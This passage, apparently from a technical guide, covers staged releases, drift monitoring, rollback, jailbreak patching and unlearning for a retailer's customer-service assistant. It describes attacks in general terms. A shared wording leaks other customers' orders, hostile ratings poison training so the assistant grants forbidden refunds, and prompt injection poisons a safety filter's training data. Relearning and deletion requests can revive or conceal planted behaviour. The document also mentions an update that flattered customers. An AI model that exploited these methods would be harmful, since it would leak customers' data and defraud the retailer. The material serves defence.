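A candidate that passes every test can still fail with real customers, who write things no tester thought of. The retailer can limit the damage with a staged release, which gives the update to a small share of customers first, then to more if the measurements stay good.

### Copied traffic

Before any customer sees the update, the retailer can run a shadow deployment, which sends the update copies of live messages and discards its replies. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports a case study of upgrades to embodied agents, such as robots, in which isolated tests caught 60% of the regressions and shadow deployment caught the other 40%. Faults in how the system retried failed actions appeared only under live timing. The split could differ for a chatbot, but the retailer's assistant also depends on other systems that can be slow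 or fail.

Copied traffic tests only one reply at a time because the customer's next message responds to the live version, not the candidate. If only the candidate asks for an order number, the customer never sees the question and can't answer it. The candidate also needs the same simulated order system as in the earlier tests.

This stage should use the software and hardware that will serve customers, because small differences in rounding and in the order of addition can make the same weights give different answers. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (Wu and Xu, 2026) measured this on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. Processing a prompt in a batch of 50 instead of alone changed the most likely next token for 1% of prompts. Switching methods for one part of the calculation, at low precision, changed it for 8%. Most changes occurred where two tokens were nearly tied, so average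 scores did not reveal them. The retailer's assistant could face such a near tie when deciding whether to approve a refund.

### From 1% of customers to all of them

Next, the retailer gives the update to a few real customers, which is called a canary release. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guide for engineers, gives the example of a faulty version that fails on 20% of requests. If 5% of traffic goes to that version, only 1% of all requests fail. The retailer has to measure each version separately, though, because an overall error rate of 1% might look normal.

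The retailer should assign each customer, not each message, to a version. Otherwise one version might continue a conversation that the other started, and the retailer couldn't tell which one caused a complaint.

Suppose 2.0% of conversations with the current version lead to a complaint, and the update would raise this to 2.5%. The number of conversations needed with each version is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

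Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two complaint rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The formula gives about 13,800 conversations per version. Collecting that many takes about 41 days at 1% of the retailer's traffic, or 333 conversations a day, and about four days at 10%.

The formula assumes that both versions handle the same number of conversations. During a small release, the current version handles far more, so its complaint rate is known more precisely and the update needs only about 7,700 conversations. Collecting that many would still take over three weeks at 1%, so the smallest stage is useful only for catching obvious failures.

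| Stage | Length | Conversations with the update | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied traffic (10%) | 2 days | 6,700 copies | Different answers, failed order lookups |
| 1% of customers | 2 days | 670 | A failure in 1 of every 200 conversations |
| 10% of customers | 7 days | 23,000 | A rise in complaints from 2.0% to 2.5% |
| 50% of customers | 7 days | 117,000 | A rise in complaints from 2.0% to 2.2% |

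The 10% stage lasts a week because customers may behave differently at weekends, although four days would give enough conversations. If complaints rise by half a point, four days at 10% would produce about 67 extra complaints, compared with 670 if everyone had the update. The team should decide in advance when it will compare the rates. If it runs the same test every day for a week and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 17%.

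Even this 18-day schedule can miss rare harms. If the update reveals another customer's address in one conversation in 100,000, there is about a one in four chance that no leak happens before full release.

### What to watch

Google recommends ranking measurements by how well they reflect problems that users notice, and using perhaps a dozen at most. The retailer could start with complaints, requests for a human, repeat contacts about the same order, refund totals, refusals, failed order lookups and response time.

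Ordinary software alarms are not enough, because a model that has become worse still returns fluent text without an error message. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) suggests also tracking the length of replies and how similar they are to earlier ones. It estimates that companies take between a day and several weeks to detect this kind of decline.

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the company already tried changes on small groups first, but its evaluations missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. One bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. After a routine change to how the company spread traffic across servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Early complaints looked like normal variation,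 and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The retailer could ask customers who report a problem for permission to read that conversation.

A drop in quality is even harder to trace when several changes overlap. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding assistant, Claude Code, none of which altered a model's weights. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write shorter answers. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation. Google strongly advises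 running only one canary release at a time.

### A changed model or changed customers

The complaint rate can also rise when the assistant hasn't changed. Suppose 4% of conversations about late parcels lead to a complaint, compared with 1% of all others. If a third of conversations are about late parcels, the overall rate is 2.0%. If that share rises to half in December, the overall rate rises to 2.5%, even though the assistant handles every subject as well as before.

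A retailer that released an update on December 1 and compared December with November would wrongly blame the update for seasonal changes. Comparing customers on the old and new versions over the same days avoids this mistake. After full release, the retailer can leave 2% of customers on the previous version, which gives it 20,000 conversations a month for comparison. It can also ask the assistant the same questions every day.

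| Complaints with the new version | Complaints with the old version | Answers to the fixed questions | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Steady | Changed at the release | The update |
| Up | Up | Unchanged | Customers, products or couriers |
| Up | Up | Changed without a release | Shared instructions, documents or serving software |

If a company rents its model, another possible cause is that the provider changed it. The best-known evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. The paper attributes the fall partly to the June version of GPT-4 being less likely to reason step by step when asked.

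*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of the study's first version, concluded that GPT-4's behavior had changed but that nothing showed a loss of ability. Many readers had taken the study as proof of such a loss. The critics objected that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The study had also marked code as a failure if the model put ordinary text around it, without checking whether the code was correct.

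The later figures cover both kinds of number and still show a fall, so the choice of numbers doesn't fully explain it. But the critics are right to distinguish behavior from capability, and the distinction matters for the retailer's fixed questions. If the right answer to every refund question is "yes", a version that has become stricter will look less competent, so the set needs similar numbers of valid and invalid requests. A change in behavior can still break a product built around the old behavior, even if the model is just as capable.

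*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper way to detect such changes. The method sends a model the letter "x", requests one token of output, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary a little between identical requests, so the test compares averages over many requests. Checking a model every hour costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. The test can detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but it is less able to detect LoRA adapters, which change the weights much less.

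The team monitored 189 services from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights. No provider confirmed a specific change. The method can't tell new weights from new serving software, and many services don't return the probabilities it uses. It works best as an alarm that prompts a company to run its full tests.

### Rolling back

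The retailer can roll back quickly only if it has prepared to do so. An old model may give worse answers with the new version's instructions, or search a document index that no longer suits it. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) therefore recommends restoring the whole recorded configuration, which for the retailer means the adapter, base model, instructions, filters, document index and serving software.

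When the retailer restores a previous model, it should keep any filter it has since retrained to stop a new attack, because the old filter would let the attack work again. It should therefore test the previous model with the newest filter before each release, so that the pair is ready to use.

The retailer should also set its triggers in advance and let the person on duty act on them without calling a meeting:

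- **Immediately:** the assistant reveals another customer's details, skips an identity check or grants a refund that the rules forbid.
- **Within an hour:** failed order lookups reach twice the rate of the current version.
- **At the planned comparison:** complaints are significantly higher than with the current version.

Restoring the old model doesn't undo what the new one did. The retailer still has to find every conversation the bad version handled, correct any false promises it made, and check the refunds it issued. A company should also rehearse the switch and time it, because switching back can be slow. OpenAI needed about a day to return everyone to the earlier GPT-4o.

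The retailer trains on every rated conversation, so it needs to quarantine feedback on the bad version. A week at full release would produce about 230,000 conversations and 4,700 ratings. If the update was flattering customers, they would have given many of those ratings for flattery, and the next update could learn it again. The retailer should label each conversation with the version that wrote the replies and exclude the bad version's conversations from training until someone has reviewed them. Some of these conversations will make good test cases. The quarantine should also cover later complaints about the bad version's promises. A customer who was promised a refund that never arrived may complain to the restored version two weeks later and give it a thumbs-down.

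The cause of the failure determines how soon the retailer can train again. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, built a system that waits after every rollback before retraining. If the new model was just worse, the system can retrain early in an emergency. If corrupted data caused the rollback, it waits until the data is clean or a long time limit runs out. On one data stream the team added later, this rule let training resume when a single fixed waiting period did not. The retailer could also try again soon after an unlucky training run, but if bad data may be the cause, it should first find any hostile ratings or logging fault.

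The same study casts doubt on whether trials and rollbacks are always worthwhile. The researchers compared seven policies on 13 data streams, none of them from chatbots. When retraining was scored as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the trial stage, and therefore any rollback, improved the result on 11 of the 13. But the score treats all wrong predictions as equally bad. For the retailer, revealing one address is much worse than misquoting the price of a kettle, so a trial is worth more than the results suggest.

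### How often to update

Frequent updates shorten customers' exposure to known flaws. If someone discovers a flaw halfway between two monthly updates, the retailer waits about 15 days for the next training run and another 18 for the staged release. Weekly training would cut the wait for the next run to three or four days. Google adds that frequent releases each contain fewer changes, which makes a fault easier to trace and reverse.

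But a company can't collect more evidence by releasing updates faster. Cursor's training cycle takes five hours. To see 13,800 conversations with an update in that time, using 10% of its traffic, the retailer would need about 20 million conversations a month, 20 times what it has. With weekly updates, it could run the four-day comparison at 10%, but would have only three days left for everything else.

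Fast updates also help attackers. A coordinated group of accounts is harder to recognize in a few hours of ratings than in a month of ratings, and attackers don't have to wait weeks to learn whether their ratings worked. If they submit 200 hostile ratings in one week, those make up 4% of the 5,000 ratings in a weekly update but 1% of the 20,000 in a monthly one.

Sadeghian and colleagues found that policies with frequent retraining did best when retraining was cheap, even on a stream with corrupted data. This supports fast updates where mistakes are minor and nobody is trying to introduce them deliberately. The retailer has attackers and relatively little traffic, so it should keep its monthly schedule and use quicker methods for urgent problems.

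### Patching against a new attack

Suppose someone shares online a way of wording requests that makes the assistant reveal other customers' orders. The order system should refuse such lookups in any case. The retailer can also change the assistant's instructions, retrain the filter that checks messages, or train the model to resist the attack.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) compared several quick defenses against six kinds of jailbreak. They gave each defense as few as one successful example of each kind, then had a language model write up to 1,000 similar attacks to train on. The tests covered new attacks of the same kinds and altered versions meant to imitate attackers who adapt.

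Retraining the filter worked best. After one example of each kind of attack, it reduced the success rate of attacks of the same kinds by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%, averaged over three assistants. Automatically written pattern-matching rules also cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than 15-fold, but were much less effective against altered ones. Extra instructions attached to each message sometimes worked better on the altered attacks than on the originals.

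All the defenses blocked more harmless messages than before, though the retrained filter's increase was very small. At the retailer's scale, a new filter that wrongly interrupts another 0.1% of conversations would affect 1,000 customers a month, perhaps to stop a few dozen attacks. Before switching the filter on, the retailer can run it over the previous day's 33,000 conversations and read what it would have blocked.

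Peng and colleagues measured speed by the number of examples needed rather than by hours, and assumed that the company had noticed the attack. The attacks and assistants they tested date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones.

Attackers can target the kind of fast retraining process that Anthropic and other companies use. Huang, Chang and colleagues showed in *Rapid Poison* (2026) that prompt injection can get poisoned examples into a filter's training data while a language model is writing variants of an attack. The filter may then block harmless messages on a chosen subject, or let real attacks through when a particular concept is present. The second effect can occur even if the poisoned examples never mention the concept, because if all the unsafe examples lack it, the filter can learn to treat its presence as a sign of safety. The retailer should have a person review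 a sample of the generated attacks, and test the new filter on safe and unsafe messages about the same subjects.

Changing the model's instructions is the quickest fix, but its effects are less predictable. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) found in *Patching LLMs Like Software* that adding a sentence such as "Generate safe responses" barely reduced toxic output. Instructions written for a specific attack, like those in Peng and colleagues' tests, seem more promising.

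Arif and colleagues got much better results from a trained prefix, 50 artificial tokens that software places before every message. Training adjusts only the prefix, to make the model respond more like a safer one. For one Llama 2 model, the prefix added 0.003% to the number of weights and improved safety about as much as adapters roughly 200 times larger. Because the model's own weights stay the same, a company can remove the prefix at any time. The tests covered toxicity, gender bias and harmful requests, and did not measure how quickly a prefix could stop a newly discovered attack.

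Instruction changes need a staged release too, because they can affect unrelated tasks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends applying them to 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back if results get worse. At the retailer, that is 1,700 to 6,700 conversations, which is enough to reveal badly formatted replies but too few to reliably detect a half-point rise in complaints.

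Retraining the assistant takes the longest and can make it refuse similar but harmless requests. For an urgent attack, the retailer should retrain the filter first, add the attack to its permanent tests, and include examples of the attack in the assistant's next monthly update. That update gives the assistant some resistance if a later version of the attack gets past the filter.

### Building on someone else's model

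A company that rents a model can usually pin a version by requesting a specific release by name instead of the newest one. Pinning prevents most unexpected changes. Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, notes that Anthropic says it does not change a model's weights without changing the version number. Yet in August 2025 a faulty upgrade to its serving software made some answers from Opus 4.1 worse for 56.5 hours. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that customers run their own automatic checks and block any update that fails them. Customers can run these checks before moving to a new version, but they can only detect an unannounced change after it happens.

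Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialized variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require faster action. Actual notice can be shorter than six months. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027.

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. The company gave exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing the retirement on November 23, 2026 for January 22, 2027. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set different retirement dates for the same models. Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic's October 2026 interface rejects temperature, a common setting that controls how random the answers are, so a program that still sends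 it gets an error.

Sixty days is not much time if a staged release takes 18 of them and the company also has to rewrite and test its instructions. The deadline is even tighter for a company that has fine-tuned a rented model. At OpenAI, a fine-tuned version shuts down with its base model, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers won't be able to start new training jobs through the self-service system. They will have to retrain elsewhere, so they need to keep training data they still have permission to use.

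The retailer avoids these deadlines if it trains its adapter on a downloaded open model, because the developer can't switch off the retailer's copy. The retailer then has to find and fix faults in that model itself. A supplier that runs assistants for several retailers should offer them pinned versions and time to test each replacement. Its contracts also need to let it withdraw a version immediately if that version starts revealing customers' details.

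## Removing data or poison after training

Returning to an earlier version solves a problem only if the company trained that version before the problem began. The retailer may need to remove data from its model because a customer asks for deletion, because it used data without permission, or because it finds poison.

When a retailer removes data because of a deletion request or missing permission, it wants the model to behave as if the data had never been used. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that such a model may still give the right answer, because it can generalize from other examples. When the data is poisoned, the retailer wants to remove the planted behavior, but it often doesn't know every conversation that caused it.

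### Why deleting the log is not enough

Suppose the customer with the missing parcel asks the retailer to delete her data. Deleting her conversation from the log and the stored training sets keeps it out of future training but leaves the weights unchanged.

The retailer can't simply subtract her conversation from the weights. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so her conversation also affected every later step. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that there is no efficient way to calculate one example's contribution to a model like this.

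An opt-out has the same limit. If a customer opts out after the June update, the June model keeps what it learned from her data, and so does any later update trained from its weights.

| Remedy | Does the data still affect the weights? | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | No, if the data entered later | Very low | Loses everything learned since |
| Retrain without the data | No | One or more full updates | Requires the rest of the training data |
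| Retrain only the affected part | No | About a tenth, with ten equal parts | Requires a special setup from the start |
| Approximate unlearning | Often | A short training run | The data may become recoverable again |
| Filter the outputs | Yes | No training | An attacker may get around the filter |

Filtering is the quickest remedy. The retailer can block any reply that contains the customer's address, but a plain list of blocked addresses would store the data she wanted deleted. *ICCU* (2026) describes a related method that gives the model rules about what to refuse, without changing its weights. Either method can protect customers while the retailer prepares a more lasting remedy.

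### Retraining from a clean checkpoint

If the June update used the customer's conversation and she asks for deletion after the August update, the retailer has to return to May's checkpoint and repeat three updates. That means training again on the 149,999 other conversations, which the retailer must have kept. This is awkward, because the retailer has to store everyone's conversations for longer to be able to delete one person's.

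Retraining also usually produces slightly different weights each time, which makes the result hard to verify. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) avoided this by recording the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and by fixing the hardware and software. It retrained a model with 2.8 billion weights after deleting a random 5% of the training examples. The result matched, bit for bit, a separate run in which those examples had no effect.

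A company has to record all this during the original training. It can then restart training just before the first deleted example. For one deletion at a random point, it repeats half the run on average. For nine, also at random points, it repeats about 90%, so scattered requests remove most of the saving.

### Split training

The retailer could use SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, a method Bourtoule and colleagues designed to reduce the computation needed to remove data from a trained model.

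1. **Divide the data.** The retailer splits its 50,000 conversations into ten equal parts and puts each conversation in only one.
2. **Train separately.** It trains one adapter on each part, and the adapters share nothing they learn.
3. **Save checkpoints.** It divides each part into five slices of 1,000 conversations. It trains an adapter on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, then trains on the first two slices and saves another, and so on.
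4. **Combine the answers.** The ten adapters vote on each token of a reply.
5. **Delete.** The retailer finds the slice that contains the conversation, returns to the checkpoint from before that slice, and retrains that one adapter without the conversation.

Without slices, one deletion takes a tenth of the computation of a full retraining. With *R* slices, the average falls to 2/3 + 1/(3*R*) of that amount, so five slices reduce it to about 7% of a full retraining.

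The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If *K* requests arrive at random and the data has *S* parts, the share the retailer must retrain, ignoring slices, is about:

1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*

| Deletion requests | Cost in one batch | Cost one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 full retrainings | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 50 |

With 500 scattered requests, all ten parts are virtually certain to need retraining. Handling the requests together requires one full retraining, instead of about 50 if they are handled one at a time, so companies have good reason to process them in batches. The GDPR generally gives a company one month to act on a request, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests, which limits how long a batch can wait.

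Splitting the data also reduces quality. In Bourtoule and colleagues' tests with 20 parts, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on simple tasks but by about 19 points on ImageNet, a large image classification task. Starting from a pretrained model made the drop in accuracy much smaller, at about four points on another image task with ten parts.

The retailer also starts from a pretrained model, but it would have to run ten adapters for every answer. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, says SISA is rarely practical for modern language models because of its storage needs and specialized training. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) reduces storage by training different LoRA layers on different slices, then switching off the layers that a deletion affects.

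If one in 1,000 of the retailer's 40,000 customers asks for deletion each month, the 40 scattered requests would require retraining on about 99% of the data. The retailer would do better to keep one adapter and retrain it once a month without the deleted conversations.

### What approximate unlearning removes

Approximate unlearning trains the existing model a little further to suppress the unwanted data. One common method, gradient difference, makes the unwanted answers less likely while training normally on answers the model should keep. Another, NPO, treats the unwanted answers much like rejected replies in preference tuning. A third, RMU, disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted data.

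*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on 40 questions and answers about fictional authors. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much of the correct answer's wording Qwen3-4B reproduced.

| Method | Removed facts | Removed facts, after retraining on a tenth of them | Removed facts, after training on unrelated instructions | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
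| None | 92.2 | – | – | 94.3 |
| Gradient difference | 20.0 | 44.8 | 21.6 | 90.4 |
| RMU | 14.6 | 89.1 | 20.9 | 94.4 |
| NPO | 19.0 | 18.8 | 19.2 | 89.2 |

RMU looked best immediately after removal. But retraining the model on a tenth of the removed facts brought back nearly all the others, so those facts had remained in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which such retraining recovered over 88% of the removed knowledge.

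The retailer's customers can't retrain its model, so the column for unrelated instructions is more relevant. The rise in that column was small, but Li and colleagues found a larger one after removing facts about real people from Llama-3.2-3B. The four main methods reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions to zero, and training on unrelated data then raised it to between 8% and 33%.

A score of zero is suspicious because a model that knew nothing would get some questions right by guessing. The model had probably learned to avoid the correct answers, and part of the later rise in its score may be a return to guessing. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore compares how quickly the unlearned model recovers the facts with how quickly a model never trained on them learns them.

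NPO resisted recovery best, but on the questions about real people it reduced accuracy from 89% to 56% on facts the model should have kept. Unlearning can also make later training less effective. After training on school math problems, Qwen3-4B scored 83.0% without prior unlearning and 77.3% after unlearning with gradient difference.

Li and colleagues' own method simulates the attack by retraining a copy of the model on the removed facts and recording how the weights change. It then trains the model to keep the facts suppressed after the same change. Adding this method to gradient difference reduced the recovery score in the table from 44.8 to 24.6 and raised the math score to 81.8%.

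### How deleted details return

The retailer's next monthly update could restore what its model has unlearned. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, made a model unlearn ten fictional authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless datasets. The first had other questions about the same authors. The second had questions about different authors but worded like the removed questions, and it restored far more of the deleted names. In one comparison, it restored names after only a few training steps, while the first dataset restored none.

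Support transcripts repeat a lot of wording. If the retailer makes its model unlearn the line about sending a replacement to Dana Whitlock, next month's data may contain thousands of similar lines about other customers, and training on them could bring the name back. Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the text in many ways before unlearning made names much less likely to return.

Compression can restore deleted data without any training. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. Four bits allow only 16 different values. If the nearest available values are 0.5 and 0.6, and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, the old and new weights both round to 0.5 and the change disappears.

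*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that four-bit compression undid much of the unlearning in Llama 2, while eight-bit compression did much less harm. The method that best withstood four-bit compression had removed the data only by badly damaging the model. A newer method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) withstood compression better, but its score for remembered facts from news articles still rose from 19.4 to 28.8 after compression. The retailer should test the compressed file that its servers will run.

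Losses from repeated unlearning also add up. *SoK* (2025) calculates that losing 3% of a model's usefulness in each round could reduce it by about 45% after 20 rounds. A retailer that unlearns every month would reach that point in less than two years. Starting each time from the original model and removing all the requested data together avoids this accumulation.

### When removal exposes someone

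Even after perfect removal, someone who can compare the model versions from before and after can recover the deleted record, as Wu and colleagues' attack showed. On its own, their retrained Llama 2 model reproduced only 1.3% of the removed passages exactly, so testing only the new version would miss most of this risk. The number of passages removed made little difference to the attack, so processing removal requests in batches probably wouldn't prevent it. The retailer should keep old checkpoints private and delete them when it no longer needs them for recovery.

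Removing data can also affect other customers. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't request deletion because the model doesn't repeat his details. After other people's data is removed, the new model repeats his details. Di, Douglas and colleagues describe in *Hidden Poison* how attackers can also exploit deletion. The attackers plant poison along with examples that hide its effect, then ask the company to delete those examples. A model that has had data removed therefore needs the same leak and safety tests as any other update.

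### Whether a model contains personal data

In the EU, the retailer's duty to change the model depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on this in December 2024. SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* (2024) explains that regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and its status depends partly on how likely it is that the data can be extracted, according to ITLawCo's *EDPB's opinion on AI and data protection*. The retailer's leak tests are therefore useful as legal evidence as well as a technical check.

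If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to delete some or all of the dataset. Odia Kagan, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, notes that they can also order the company to delete the model if that is proportionate. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists retraining as another option. An ordinary deletion request doesn't automatically lead to any of these orders, and the opinion doesn't settle when a company must retrain a model to satisfy such a request.

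The EDPB published draft guidelines on anonymization on July 7, 2026, and took comments until October 30. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that under the draft, the same dataset could be personal data for one organization and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. If regulators apply this to models, the retailer may find it harder than an outsider to claim that its model is anonymous, because it also holds the customer records that could identify people.

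### US orders to destroy models

In the US, the FTC has ordered companies to delete models as well as data, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces it to the 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete any algorithms derived from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users.

In January 2021 the FTC reached a similar settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had used facial recognition by default while telling users they had to turn it on, and had kept photos after promising to delete them when users deactivated their accounts. Everalbum neither admitted nor denied this. It had 90 days to delete any model developed even partly with the improperly obtained data.

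That wording could apply to far more than one update. If the retailer trained its June model on 2,000 conversations without permission, a similar order would probably cover that model and every later model trained from its weights.

The FTC now seems less inclined to issue such orders. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which had given users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai in 2014. OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, agreed not to misrepresent their privacy policies. They paid no fine because the FTC lacked authority to fine them for these violations. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, later said it had deleted 3 million photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

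On the day the FTC announced that settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador called deleting data and algorithms "the more extreme measures" but said all options remained open, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* notes that other enforcers and private litigants have also started to seek this remedy, so companies may still face it even if the FTC is cautious about using it.

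### Two hundred poisoned ratings, found two updates late

Suppose the retailer's June update included 200 hostile ratings that trained the assistant to grant refunds the rules forbid. The retailer discovers this in August, after releasing two more updates. Its usual fallback, the July version, has the same problem, so the retailer has to go back to the May version.

It should do this immediately, keep its newest filters, and have the order system reject the forbidden refunds. May's model can still give current policies because it looks them up in the document store.

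| What may be affected | Why | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| June model | It trained on the poisoned ratings | Withdraw it |
| July and August models | They continued from June's weights | Withdraw both |
| June's training set | It contains the ratings | Remove them and search for more |
| July's and August's training sets | They may contain replies from poisoned models and more hostile ratings | Remove or rewrite the refund conversations |
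| Conversations collected for September | A poisoned model wrote the replies | Quarantine them |
| Reward and judge models | They may have trained on the same ratings | Retrain them before the assistant |
| Test questions and synthetic conversations | Their model answers may include forbidden refunds | Check them against the rules |

The retailer should assume that it hasn't found all the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) warns that even full retraining fails if some poison remains in the data. If the attacker planted 260 ratings and the retailer removes only 200, the other 60 might still have an effect. The retailer should therefore remove all feedback from accounts linked to the attack and have staff review the other refund conversations from those months.

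Approximate unlearning is a poor substitute for retraining when removing poison. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods failed against several kinds of poisoning in image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget.

Once the data is clean, the retailer can retrain from May's checkpoint on all three months of conversations, up to 150,000 in total. If it can't tell what else the poison changed, it should leave out the July and August sets and train on new conversations handled by May's version. This loses some recent improvements but avoids training on the poisoned models' replies. Before release, the retailer should compare the rebuilt model with May's version on refund requests, including the kinds of prompts the attacker used.

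The late discovery also makes it harder to find the affected customers. Refund records should reveal most of the forbidden payments, but if the retailer deletes unused conversations after 30 days, it may be unable to see what the assistant told customers in June.
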